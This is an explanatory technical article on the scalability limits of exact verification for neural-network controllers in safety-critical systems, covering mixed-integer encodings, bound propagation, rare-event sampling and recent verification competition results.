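# Scalability limits of exact verification for safety-critical sequential decision systems

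## What is being verified, and what counts as exact

A sequential decision system acts repeatedly, and each action changes the situation it faces next. Aircraft collision-avoidance software is a standard example. Every second it issues an advisory to the pilot, such as "do not climb". The pilot responds, and the aircraft's new altitude and climb rate become the input for the next advisory. Driving controllers and automatic drug pumps have the same structure. Such a system is safety-critical if its failures can injure or kill people. Before deployment, engineers and regulators want to know whether it can fail and how often it will.

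Two approaches are meant to avoid approximation bias, an error that remains however long the computer runs. Mixed-integer verification rewrites the controller as an optimisation problem in which some variables must be 0 or 1, then searches for any run that ends in failure. Importance sampling simulates the system under conditions that make failure more common, then corrects the failure count for the altered conditions. The computation they require, or their error, grows with the size of the controller's neural network or the number of decisions in a run, sometimes exponentially. Much of the field's research is on slowing that growth or making do with a weaker guarantee.

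### A pendulum under random pushes

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe a benchmark in which a small neural network stabilises an inverted pendulum by applying a torque at its pivot. The network has two hidden layers of 25 neurons, and each neuron applies the ReLU function, max(x, 0). Their version has no outside disturbance. Adding a random push d at every step, much as Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, did to a pendulum with a hand-written controller, gives these equations:

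θ(t+1) = θ(t) + 0.05 · ω(t)

ω(t+1) = ω(t) + 0.05 · [2 sin θ(t) + 8 · u(θ(t), ω(t)) + d(t)]

Here θ is the angle from upright in radians, ω is the angular velocity, and u is the torque the network outputs. Each step lasts 0.05 seconds, and the term 2 sin θ is the pull of gravity.

The pair (θ, ω) is the state. The network is the policy, or controller, which maps the current state to an action. The push is the disturbance, an input from the environment that the policy does not control. The policy and pendulum form a closed loop because the output of each is the next input of the other. The horizon T is the number of steps under study, here 20, which cover one second of motion. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions over that horizon. The unsafe set contains the states that the designer wants to rule out. In this benchmark, these are states with an angle outside the range from 0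 to 1 radian (about 57 degrees) from step 10 onwards. The pendulum starts at an angle between 1 and 1.175 radians, so the network has half a second to bring it into the range and must then keep it there.

The network and the equations of motion are deterministic, so the starting state and the twenty pushes determine the whole trajectory. A trajectory is therefore a function of 22 numbers, two for the starting state and one for each push. Verification means determining whether any point in a region of this 22-dimensional space leads to the unsafe set, and how probable such points are in total.

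### Whether it can fail, and how often

Verification can check whether any trajectory can fail, or compute how often trajectories fail. The first, worst-case verification, needs a set of allowed starting states and a set of allowed pushes, and the system is safe if no combination of them leads to the unsafe set at any step. The second, probabilistic verification, needs a probability distribution over starts and pushes. It computes the failure probability μ, the chance that a trajectory drawn from that distribution enters the unsafe set.

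The worst-case and probabilistic answers can differ greatly. In one version of the pendulum that Corso and colleagues simulated in 2022, the strongest push in a given direction has a 1.6 percent chance of occurring at each step. Suppose a better-controlled pendulum would fall only after twenty such pushes in a row. A worst-case verifier would correctly return "unsafe" and give that sequence as its counterexample, though its probability would be about 10⁻³⁶. If the pushes instead follow a bell curve, their size has no limit, and a big enough push defeats any controller. The worst-case answer is then "unsafe" for good and bad controllers alike, and only the probability of failure distinguishes them. A useful worst-case analysis therefore needs a maximum push size, which the engineer has to choose before any proof begins.

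Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, divide the work more finely. Formal verification proves safety against all disturbances. Falsification looks for one sequence of disturbances that causes a failure, most-likely-failure analysis looks for the most probable such sequence, and failure probability estimation computes μ. One counterexample is enough to disprove safety against all disturbances, but a search that finds none does not prove it. Formal verification needs access to the system's internals, such as a neural network's weights. The other tasks require only running the system and observing what happens, so they can still be used on controllers far too large to analyse.

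### Sound, complete and unbiased

For the worst-case question, a verifier is sound if it never returns "safe" for an unsafe system. It is complete, or exact, if it always returns the correct answer, safe or unsafe, given enough time. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, list three possible outputs of a verifier: true, false and unknown. The third explains why soundness alone is cheap. A program that printed "unknown" every time would be perfectly sound, and useless. (They use "complete" more narrowly, for a verifier that returns "true" whenever the property holds. A program that printed "true" every time would qualify, so the word is worth something for safety only in company with soundness.)

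Many practical tools are sound but incomplete. They work with the reachable set, which is all the states the closed loop can be in at a given step. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on one such tool, treats computing this set exactly as intractable in general for neural controllers with nonlinear dynamics. The tools instead compute an over-approximation, which contains every reachable state and possibly others. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe states, the system cannot reach one. If it does contain unsafe states, the system may still never reach any of them, so Akinwande and colleagues classify the result as inconclusive.

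Even a complete verifier's result holds only for the model it receives. A mixed-integer program can express a ReLU network without error because the network is piecewise linear. But the program has to replace the curved sin θ term in the pendulum's equations with straight-line bounds, so the result is exact for the network and a simplified version of the physics. The result also does not necessarily hold for the network as it runs on real hardware. Szász and colleagues proved that soundness for a network in ideal arithmetic does not carry over to the deployed network, where rounding and the order of operations alter the outputs.

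For the probabilistic question, "exact" has a weaker sense. Importance sampling draws N trajectories from a changed distribution q, the proposal, in place of the true distribution p. It then computes

estimate of μ = (1/N) · Σ w(xᵢ) · [1 if xᵢ fails, otherwise 0], with w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

The importance weight w corrects for sampling from the proposal instead of the true distribution. A failing trajectory that is a thousand times more probable under the proposal counts for one thousandth. The estimate is unbiased provided that the proposal can produce every failure possible under the true distribution. Unbiased means that the average of the estimates would approach μ if the experiment were repeated many times. Any single estimate still has sampling error, so the method is exact only on average.

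That qualification is important when failures are rare. For example, an experiment might run 1,000 simulations of a system with μ = 10⁻⁶, leaving the distribution unchanged so that every weight equals 1. In about 999 of 1,000 such experiments, no run fails and the estimate is zero. In the remaining experiment, one run fails and the estimate is 0.001, a thousand times too high. The estimates average 10⁻⁶ over all these experiments, which is correct, but no single estimate is close to that value.

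### Safe steps and safe runs

Checking one decision takes much less computation than checking a whole trajectory, and Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, rate single-decision methods as the most mature in the field. In their example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead, and the verifier proves that the policy never selects "forward" for any sensor noise within stated limits. A robot could pass that check everywhere and still make a series of permitted turns that leaves it stuck in a corner. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of an automated drug-delivery system, likewise notes that checking a network in isolation cannot establish that the closed loop stays safe over time.

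Small risks also accumulate. Suppose a policy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing at each step, independently of every other step. The chance of at least one failure in T steps is then 1 − 0.9999ᵀ, which is about 1 percent over 100 steps, 9.5 percent over 1,000 and 63 percent over 10,000. A system that issues one advisory per second takes 10,000 steps in under three hours. To keep the total risk over those 10,000 steps at 1 in 10,000, the chance of failure per step would have to be about 1 in 100 million.

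Closed loops rarely have that independence. For example, a pendulum that leans too far at step 12 will probably still lean too far at step 13. Without independence, the per-step figure is consistent with a risk over 10,000 steps as low as 1 in 10,000, if the failures all fall in the same few runs, or as high as 100 percent, if no two fall in the same run. One-step checks do extend to whole runs if they show that every state in some safe region leads only to states in that region, which is the idea behind safety certificates.

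### The price of counting failures

The plainest way to estimate μ is to simulate N trajectories from the true distribution and divide the number of failures by N. This is Monte Carlo estimation, and its cost is the benchmark that any cleverer sampler has to beat. Each run outputs 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. That output has mean μ and variance μ(1−μ), so its relative error, the standard deviation of a single run's output divided by μ, is √((1−μ)/μ). Averaging N independent runs divides the standard deviation by √N. For the average to have a relative accuracy of ε, N must satisfy

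√((1−μ)/(μ·N)) < ε, which rearranges to N > (1−μ)/(μ·ε²)

Corso and colleagues (2022) work through an example with μ = 10⁻⁹, which they consider realistic for safety-critical systems, and an accuracy of 10 percent. The formula gives 1/(10⁻⁹ × 0.01) = 10¹¹ simulations, which would take a little over three years at a thousand per second.

Estimating the probability μ of a rare failure to within 10 percent takes about 100 observed failures, so μ = 10⁻⁹ requires about 10¹¹ runs. Accuracy of 1 percent takes about 10,000 failures. For a pendulum that fails twice in 100,000 runs, 10 percent accuracy takes about five million simulations, which is how many Corso and colleagues ran to set the reference value for their experiment. Showing only that μ is below some limit takes fewer runs than measuring it.

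Network size, horizon and dimension do not appear in the formula, so they affect the number of simulations only if they change μ. A larger network or a longer horizon makes each simulation slower, roughly in proportion. Plain simulation needs many runs because failures are rare.

### Where the other costs come from

Methods that avoid waiting for rare failures run into costs of a different kind, and these have three separate sources.

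The first is network size. A ReLU is unstable if its input can be either negative or positive over the inputs under study, and each unstable neuron can double the number of cases an exact verifier has to consider. The pendulum's 50 neurons allow 2⁵⁰ on-off patterns, about 10¹⁵, although the great majority can never occur because there are only two inputs. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. Marzari and colleagues note that computing the complete set of failing inputs, rather than finding one, is #P-hard. Researchers believe this class of counting problems is harder still.

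A longer horizon makes both exact verification and sampling harder. Verifying 20 decisions exactly requires 20 linked copies of the network. A sampler needs no copies, but if there is one random disturbance per step, its proposal distribution has to cover 20 random numbers for a 20-step run and 10,000 for a 10,000-step run.

Even a single step is harder to verify when the system has more state variables. A grid with 100 cells along each axis covers the pendulum's two state variables with 10,000 cells. For an aircraft model with 12 state variables, the same grid would need 10²⁴. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which presents the results of a yearly competition for closed-loop verifiers, includes one such model among its benchmarks. No controller in the 2026 round has more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers, yet there were still some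 benchmarks that no tool could solve.

These factors affect the methods differently. Mixed-integer verification is limited mainly by the number of unstable neurons, which grows with the horizon because every time step adds more. Bound propagation, which passes guaranteed upper and lower bounds through a network layer by layer, can handle much larger networks, but its bounds tend to loosen from one time step to the next. Importance sampling only runs the network, so the number of neurons hardly affects it, but its main limitation is long horizons.

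### Every guarantee is relative to a model

A failure probability depends on a distribution of disturbances that experts specified or someone fitted to data, and small errors in that distribution can have large effects. Suppose a failure requires a single disturbance of at least six standard deviations in one direction, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁹ under a normal distribution. If the real standard deviation is 10 percent larger than modeled, the real probability is about 25 times higher. More simulation from the same model would never reveal the error. Marzari and colleagues list this kind of mismatch between model and environment among the field's open problems.

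Worst-case proofs depend on the model just as much. One benchmark in the 2026 competition is a neural collision-avoidance system whose advisories leave the pilot some choice of acceleration. Two tools, CORA and CROWN-Reach, proved that an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second keeps its vertical separation from the other aircraft if the pilot always picks the middle of the permitted accelerations. Both found a violation if the pilot instead always picks the acceleration that brings the two aircraft closer together.

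Verdicts on the pendulum controller differ because the analyses treat time differently. Sasaki and colleagues report that three tools proved the controller safe on the assumption that the network reads the state every 0.05 seconds and holds its torque constant in between. A fourth tool, immrax, models the network as responding continuously, and under that assumption a run from one corner of the starting region is still outside the safe range after half a second. The specification also fails in the version that Akinwande and colleagues analyse, which keeps the 0.05-second steps but treats the pendulum's rate of change as constant within each one. All of these versions use the same network, starting states and permitted angles.

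## Mixed-integer verification of a single decision

The smallest exact verification problem for a policy is to determine whether any input in a given region can make the network output a forbidden action. This doesn't require a model of the system's physics, so for a ReLU network the problem can be encoded exactly as a mixed-integer program. Solving time depends less on the network's size than on how tightly the solver can bound the values inside it.

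### Writing a ReLU as linear constraints

A ReLU neuron computes h = max(y, 0), where y is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant. Suppose that, over the whole input region, y stays between a negative lower bound l and a positive upper bound u. The encoding introduces a variable z, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

h ≥ 0

h ≥ y

h ≤ y − l·(1 − z)

h ≤ u·z

Setting z = 1 turns the third constraint into h ≤ y. Together with h ≥ y, this forces h = y, so the neuron is on. Setting z = 0 turns the fourth into h ≤ 0, which forces h = 0 and y ≤ 0, so the neuron is off. The constraints therefore allow exactly the values that the ReLU can produce.

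Optimisation researchers call this the big-M encoding because l and u act as a large constant M that switches a constraint off when it should not apply. Any valid bounds, even minus and plus one million, give the right answer, but the solving time depends on the bounds chosen.

### A two-neuron policy, checked by hand

Take a toy policy with one input s, between −1 and 1, and two neurons:

h₁ = max(s, 0)

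h₂ = max(s − 0.5, 0)

torque = h₁ − 2·h₂

The torque is zero for negative s, rises to 0.5 at s = 0.5 and falls back to zero at s = 1. The specification is that the torque never exceeds 0.6, which is true, and the solver has to prove it.

The first neuron's input lies between −1 and 1, and the second's between −1.5 and 0.5. The program is to maximise h₁ − 2·h₂ subject to −1 ≤ s ≤ 1 and

h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ s, h₁ ≤ s + (1 − z₁), h₁ ≤ z₁

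h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ s − 0.5, h₂ ≤ s − 0.5 + 1.5·(1 − z₂), h₂ ≤ 0.5·z₂

Two neurons allow four settings of z₁ and z₂, and a solver could try them all. With 50 neurons there are 2⁵⁰ settings, too many to try, so the solver uses branch-and-bound instead.

The solver first relaxes the problem by letting z₁ and z₂ take any value from 0 to 1. This gives a linear program, which is quick to solve. Every real behaviour of the network still satisfies the constraints, so the relaxed maximum cannot be lower than the true one. Here the relaxed maximum is 0.75, at s = 0.5, with z₁ = 0.75 and h₁ = 0.75. A real neuron would output 0.5 at that point.

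Since 0.75 is above the limit of 0.6, the relaxation has proved nothing. Running the actual network at s = 0.5 gives 0.5, which is not a violation either. (If the limit had been 0.4, this check would have produced a genuine counterexample and ended the search.)

So the solver branches on the first neuron. With z₁ = 0, h₁ is zero and the torque cannot exceed 0. With z₁ = 1, h₁ equals s, and the relaxed maximum is 0.5. Both values are below 0.6, so the proof is complete after three linear programs.

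The solver never had to split the second neuron. That neuron enters the torque with a negative weight, so only the lower limits on h₂ matter, and the relaxation leaves those exact.

### The relaxation gap

When z may be fractional, the two upper constraints on h allow the most room at z = (y − l)/(u − l). Substituting that value gives

h ≤ u·(y − l)/(u − l)

This is the straight line from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u). A relaxed neuron can take any value in the triangle between that line and the ReLU's bent curve. The triangle is tallest at y = 0, where the true output is zero and the relaxed output can be as high as

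−u·l/(u − l)

With bounds of ±1 this gap is 0.5, and with bounds of ±10 it is 5. The gap is small when one bound is close to zero, so bounds of −10 and 0.1 give a gap of about 0.1. In the toy policy, replacing the first neuron's bounds of ±1 with ±10 raises the relaxed maximum from 0.75 to 5.25, although the network is the same.

A simplified calculation shows how looser bounds enlarge the search. Suppose that 20 neurons each add their full gap to the relaxed output, that splitting a neuron removes only its own gap, and that the true maximum is 5 units below the limit. The solver can close a branch once its remaining gaps total 5 or less. With bounds of ±1, ten neurons can stay unsplit, and splitting the other ten gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, final cases. With bounds of ±10, only one neuron can stay unsplit, and splitting the other 19 gives 2¹⁹, or 524,288, final cases. Real searches usually need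 fewer cases, because splitting one neuron also tightens the bounds on neurons in later layers.

### Why the number of neurons misleads

If l is zero or more, the neuron is on over the whole region and h = y. If u is zero or less, it is off and h = 0. In either case the neuron is stable and needs no 0/1 variable, so only unstable neurons can require a branch.

Stability depends on the input region as well as the weights. If s in the toy policy ran only from 0.6 to 1, both neurons would always be on and the problem would be one linear program. If the region is a single point, every neuron in any network is stable.

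Even unstable neurons do not switch independently. Each of the 25 neurons in the first layer of the pendulum controller switches along a straight line in the plane of angle and angular velocity. Twenty-five lines divide a plane into at most 326 regions, so the layer has at most 326 on-off patterns, compared with 2²⁵ (about 34 million) if the neurons switched independently.

Networks with identical architecture can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a yearly contest for network verifiers. Konstantin Kaulen trained two image classifiers with the same architecture, one to withstand pixel changes of up to 2/255 of full brightness and the other changes of up to 8/255. A leading verifier had 1,000 seconds per image to check each network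 on 10,000 images. It ran out of time on 1,433 images for the first network and 132 for the second, even though the second was checked against larger changes. Training for larger changes probably leaves fewer neurons unstable. It also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, which is 85 percent for the first network and 58 percent for the second.

ReluSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen that supplies another of the contest's benchmarks, is designed to use the same effect. It rewrites a network to compute the same function with more unstable neurons, which makes the same property harder to verify.

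### Tightening the bounds first

Interval arithmetic is the fastest way to compute the bounds l and u for each neuron. It uses the ranges of the neurons in one layer to find the widest possible range for each neuron in the next. These bounds can be loose because the method ignores dependencies between neurons. For example, a network can compute the absolute value of s as max(s, 0) + max(−s, 0). For s between −1 and 1, each of the two neurons outputs a value between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic bounds the sum by 2. The true maximum is 1, because at most one of the neurons is nonzero for any s.

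Linear bound propagation avoids this error by keeping each bound as a function of the input. The first neuron's output is at most (s + 1)/2 and the second's is at most (1 − s)/2, so their sum is at most 1. CROWN is the best-known such method, and its successor α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of the linear bounds to make them tighter.

Optimisation-based bound tightening takes longer but gives tighter bounds. It solves two optimisation problems for each neuron to find the largest and smallest values of y. If these problems keep their 0/1 variables, the bounds are the tightest possible, but each problem is then a small verification task.

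In *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues (2024) measured how much better bounds help a solver. They gave Gurobi, a general-purpose solver, bounds from five methods on 85 questions about handwritten-digit classifiers with 756 neurons on average. Their own method includes only a few layers in each tightening problem. The time limit was 20 minutes per question, and the average times include both tightening and solving.

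| Source of the bounds | Neurons left unstable (average) | Questions settled, of 85 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 634 | 37 | 712 s |
| CROWN | 302 | 62 | 349 s |
| α-CROWN | 269 | 61 | 346 s |
| Optimisation over all preceding layers | 102 | 79 | 202 s |
| Optimisation over a few layers at a time | 102 | 80 | 155 s |

Every row used the same networks and questions. Part of the improvement came from hardware, because the optimisation methods tightened a whole layer at once on 512 processor threads, which few users have.

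For controllers, the benefit depends on what else the mixed-integer program contains. Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, trained 200 small networks to imitate a slower controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step. They computed the largest possible difference between each network's action and the slower controller's. Half of the networks had six layers of ten neurons, and the rest had one layer of 60.

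Gurobi solved 67 of the 100 deep networks within an hour with interval bounds and 73 with exact bounds. For the wide networks, it solved 19 and 25. The improvement is small because the program also has to encode the controller being imitated, and tighter bounds on the network don't make that part easier to solve.

The effect was much larger when Sosnin and Tsay linked four copies of the network to cover four time steps. For deep networks that every method could solve, the average solving time fell from 996 seconds to 6. But computing the exact bounds took 1,126 seconds, so the method saves time overall only for someone with several questions about the same network.

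### How hard the problem is in the worst case

No choice of bounds removes the worst case. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a given region contains an input that produces a given kind of output is NP-complete. Membership in NP is the easy half of the proof, because anyone with a failing input can confirm it quickly by running the network.

For the other half, Katz and colleagues showed how to turn any 3-SAT problem into a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. Each variable becomes a network input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not a" becomes 1 − a. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the three terms of a clause, one ReLU is enough to evaluate it:

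clause = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

This equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 otherwise. The sum over n clauses equals n only if every clause holds.

The network must also penalize inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. It can do this with the expression max(0, a) − max(0, 2a − 1), which, for a between 0 and 1, is zero only at the two ends. The expression printed by Katz and colleagues is also zero at a = 0.5, so setting every variable to 0.5 would satisfy any formula. Their construction therefore needs this correction. A verifier that finds an input with a clause sum of n and no penalty has solved the 3-SAT problem, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks would also solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP quickly.

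A problem that is hard in the worst case can still have easy instances. One benchmark in the 2026 contest consists of 100 networks built in this way from random formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all 100.

A single counterexample is enough to prove an "unsafe" verdict, but the evidence for a "safe" verdict is the entire search tree, with every branch closed. No general method is known for making that evidence short.

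The link to 3-SAT also shows why computing the complete set of unsafe inputs is #P-hard. If each satisfying assignment corresponds to a small unsafe region of the same size, the number of assignments can be calculated from the total volume of those regions. In a comparison that Marzari and colleagues reproduce, exact enumeration for a vertical collision-avoidance network took 6,352 seconds, while sampling-based estimates took less than one second.

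Until recently, theorists could use the Exponential Time Hypothesis to prove a stronger result than NP-hardness. The hypothesis held that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes time exponential in n. The construction above uses one neuron per clause and two per variable, and the hardest formulas need only a number of clauses proportional to n, so the hypothesis implied that verifying a network with m unstable neurons takes time exponential in m in the worst case. Theorists also used it to argue that, for a network with few inputs, no method could do much better than checking every linear piece in turn.

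Both arguments lost their support in October 2026, when AI systems refuted the hypothesis. Lance Fortnow (2026) describes OpenAI's refutation, which has a machine-checked proof, in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic (2026) published another in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, where 2^o(n) is a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than n.

The lower bounds for verification may still be true, but proving them now requires a different argument. Verification is still NP-hard, because that result never depended on the hypothesis, and whether P equals NP remains open. The new algorithm does not directly provide a faster verifier. Translating a network into 3-SAT requires variables for the binary digits of every weighted sum, so the formula has far more variables than the network has neurons, and solving it can take longer than ordinary branching even with the smaller exponent.

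### From days to seconds on the same networks

The standard test case for verifiers comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system originally used a table of more than two gigabytes, which is large for certified aircraft hardware, so engineers explored replacing it with 45 neural networks that together take up less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs, which describe the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft. It selects either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

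Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with a single layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Reluplex, written by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method for linear programs. It lets a neuron's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, repairs the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a neuron only after five repairs have failed to fix it. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) points out that Reluplex is also a form of branch-and-bound, since each split creates a subproblem for each state of the neuron.

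One property of ACAS Xu limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks and timed out on the other four. The 41 proofs took 394,517 seconds in total, or about two hours and 40 minutes each, and averaged 37,000 splits. By comparison, 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the neurons fixed the state of all the others.

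General solvers performed poorly at the time. On eight simpler questions, Gurobi answered three within about a second and failed to answer the other five in four hours each. According to its logs, it failed whenever it had to split cases. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any one. Also in 2017, Vincent Tjeng, Kai Xiao and Russ Tedrake published a mixed-integer formulation that became a standard reference. Zhao and colleagues build on it.

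By 2026 the ACAS Xu benchmark had become easy. Three tools in that year's contest answered all 186 questions within the limit of 116 seconds each. The winner, α,β-CROWN, often took about two seconds per question. It runs on a graphics processor, so better hardware accounts for some of the improvement.

### How bound propagation replaced the linear program

α,β-CROWN also searches by branch-and-bound, but it usually does not solve a linear program in each branch. It uses bound propagation instead, and the toy policy shows how little this can lose.

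The upper limit on the torque requires a lower limit on h₂. Any line α·(s − 0.5) with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU, so every such α gives a valid bound:

torque ≤ (s + 1)/2 − 2α·(s − 0.5)

The right-hand side can reach 1 with α = 0 and 3 with α = 1. With α = 0.25, the terms in s cancel and the bound is 0.75 everywhere, the same as the linear program's. After the split that turns the first neuron on, h₁ equals s, and α = 0.5 gives a bound of exactly 0.5.

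The program finds good slopes by gradient descent, the method also used to train networks. According to Sosnin and Tsay, converged slopes give the same bounds as the relaxed big-M program. The search can stop at any point without losing soundness, because a poor slope can only loosen the bounds.

The β in the name is a coefficient used to handle splits. In a branch where a neuron's input y must be positive, the method can add β·y to the upper bound for any β ≥ 0. The bound remains valid because this term is never negative within the branch. The term is negative for inputs outside the branch, which stops those inputs from inflating the maximum.

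These computations are all matrix multiplications, which a graphics processor can do for a large batch of branches at once. General solvers mostly solve linear programs by the simplex method, a long chain of dependent steps that is hard to run in parallel. α,β-CROWN may compute looser bounds than a linear program would, so it may need more branches, but it processes them much faster.

A fast method can still be complete, because once a branch has fixed every unstable neuron, the network is linear there and the relaxation has no gap. Marzari and colleagues list the method as complete if it branches exhaustively or calls a linear-programming solver. A search that stops at a time limit before meeting this condition returns "unknown", like an incomplete tool.

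α,β-CROWN still uses a mixed-integer solver for smaller networks, applying the big-M formulation with l and u from its own bound propagation. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the same split by network size for the previous year, when α,β-CROWN also won. Its developers had just added a step that discards parts of a branch already proved safe. They report that this more than halved the size and running time of the search on one set of control problems.

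### What verifiers could solve in 2026

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions (94 percent) in the main track of the 2026 contest, proving 1,982 properties and finding 1,182 counterexamples. That share somewhat overstates what current verifiers can do, because 1,080 of the questions concern very small text classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. Without those questions, the share is 91 percent.

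The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

Results for individual benchmarks vary much more than the total suggests. The table shows the winner's results on a selection of benchmarks, ordered by network size. Where limits differed between questions, the table gives the average limit.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Time limit per question | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
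|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs, binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 36 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 min | 18 of 18 |

The largest network has a perfect score, and a network with about a two-thousandth as many parameters has the worst. Much of this difference comes from how the benchmarks' creators chose the questions. Some VGG-16 questions allow only one pixel to change, which should leave almost every neuron stable. The creators of the transformer benchmark removed every question that a basic attack or bound could settle, leaving only difficult ones. In the traffic-sign benchmark, all 36 answers were counterexamples, so no tool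 proved any property.

SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry also by Kaulen, shows how much branching adds. It searches for a counterexample by gradient descent, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN once each, and stops if they fail. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982. On ACAS Xu it proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold. Attacks find most counterexamples with little computation, and the much slower branching search is mainly needed to prove that none exist.

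The computation required is now holding back research on robust classifiers. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 timed out. Kaulen selected 60 questions about these networks for the contest, many of them deliberately hard. The winner settled 38 of them, with an average limit of six minutes per question.

A verifier that is complete in theory can still give wrong answers in practice. Verifiers mostly calculate with rounded numbers, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that Reluplex's precautions against rounding error did not guarantee correct results. In 2026 the competition organisers recorded 94 wrong answers or invalid counterexamples from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner.

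Some wrong "safe" answers would go unnoticed. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT returned "safe" for all 200 questions, 77 more than α,β-CROWN could prove. The organisers count a "safe" answer as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. The benchmark's creators had already removed nearly every question for which an attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose an unsound verifier.

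Verification of policies from reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and error, shows the same shift away from general solvers. Marzari and colleagues plotted total running time against the number of properties verified. On ACAS Xu, many of the methods had similar running times. On policies for balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and steering an aircraft back to its formation, bound propagation was faster than exact solvers, and the gap widened as the number of properties grew. Each property concerned a single decision under bounded sensor noise.

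## Encoding many time steps in one exact problem

Checking a single decision doesn't cover what happens next, so to check a whole run exactly, engineers add the system's dynamics to the mixed-integer program and repeat the encoding for each time step. The number of 0/1 variables grows in proportion to the number of steps, but solving time usually grows much faster. Recent exact analyses of neural controllers cover between four and twenty steps.

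### Unrolling the loop

Unrolling a closed loop means giving every time step its own variables for the state, the neurons and the action, then linking each step to the next. If the dynamics are linear, the program for horizon T is to find values such that

s(0) is in the starting set

u(t) = network(s(t)), for t = 0, …, T − 1

s(t+1) = A·s(t) + B·u(t) + d(t), for t = 0, …, T − 1

s(T) is in the unsafe set

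A and B are fixed matrices, and d(t) is the push at step t, within its stated limits. Each network line stands for a full set of big-M constraints. Each step needs its own 0/1 variables, because a neuron that is on at step 3 may be off at step 4.

If the solver finds values that satisfy every constraint, they describe a failing trajectory. If it proves that no such values exist, no trajectory is unsafe at step T. Checking the earlier steps too requires either one program per step or one larger program with extra 0/1 variables that indicate the step at which the failure happens.

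The pushes are continuous variables, so only the unstable neurons add binary variables, one per neuron at each time step. A controller with 100 unstable neurons needs 2,000 binary variables over 20 steps, which allow 2²⁰⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁶⁰². The pendulum controller's 50 neurons would need up to 1,000 binary variables over the same number of steps.

### Why later steps are harder

A very small loop shows what happens to the bounds. The state s starts between −1 and 1, and the controller has two neurons:

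u(t) = 0.5·max(s(t), 0) − 0.5·max(−s(t), 0)

s(t+1) = s(t) − u(t)

The action is always half the state, so the state halves at every step. Interval arithmetic doesn't capture this because it treats the state and the two neurons as independent. For a state within ±1, it gives an action within ±0.5 and a next state within ±1.5, so its bounds grow by 50% at each step instead of halving.

| Decision | True range of s | Interval bounds on s | Relaxation gap of each neuron |
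|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | ±1 | ±1 | 0.5 |
| 2nd | ±0.5 | ±1.5 | 0.75 |
| 3rd | ±0.25 | ±2.25 | 1.125 |
| 20th | ±0.000002 | ±2,217 | 1,108 |

These bounds are still valid, so the encoding stays exact, but the solver has to do much more branching.

Wide bounds also add variables. Suppose the controller had a third neuron, max(s − 2, 0), for emergencies. The neuron never actually switches on, and the bounds are tight enough to prove this at the first two decisions. At the third, the upper bound on s reaches 2.25, so the neuron counts as unstable and needs a 0/1 variable at that step and every later one.

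Linear bound propagation finds the exact ranges for the original two-neuron loop, but in larger networks it too loses some precision at each step. The benefit of better bounds therefore grows with the horizon. This probably explains why tighter bounds helped much more with Sosnin and Tsay's four linked copies of a network than with one copy.

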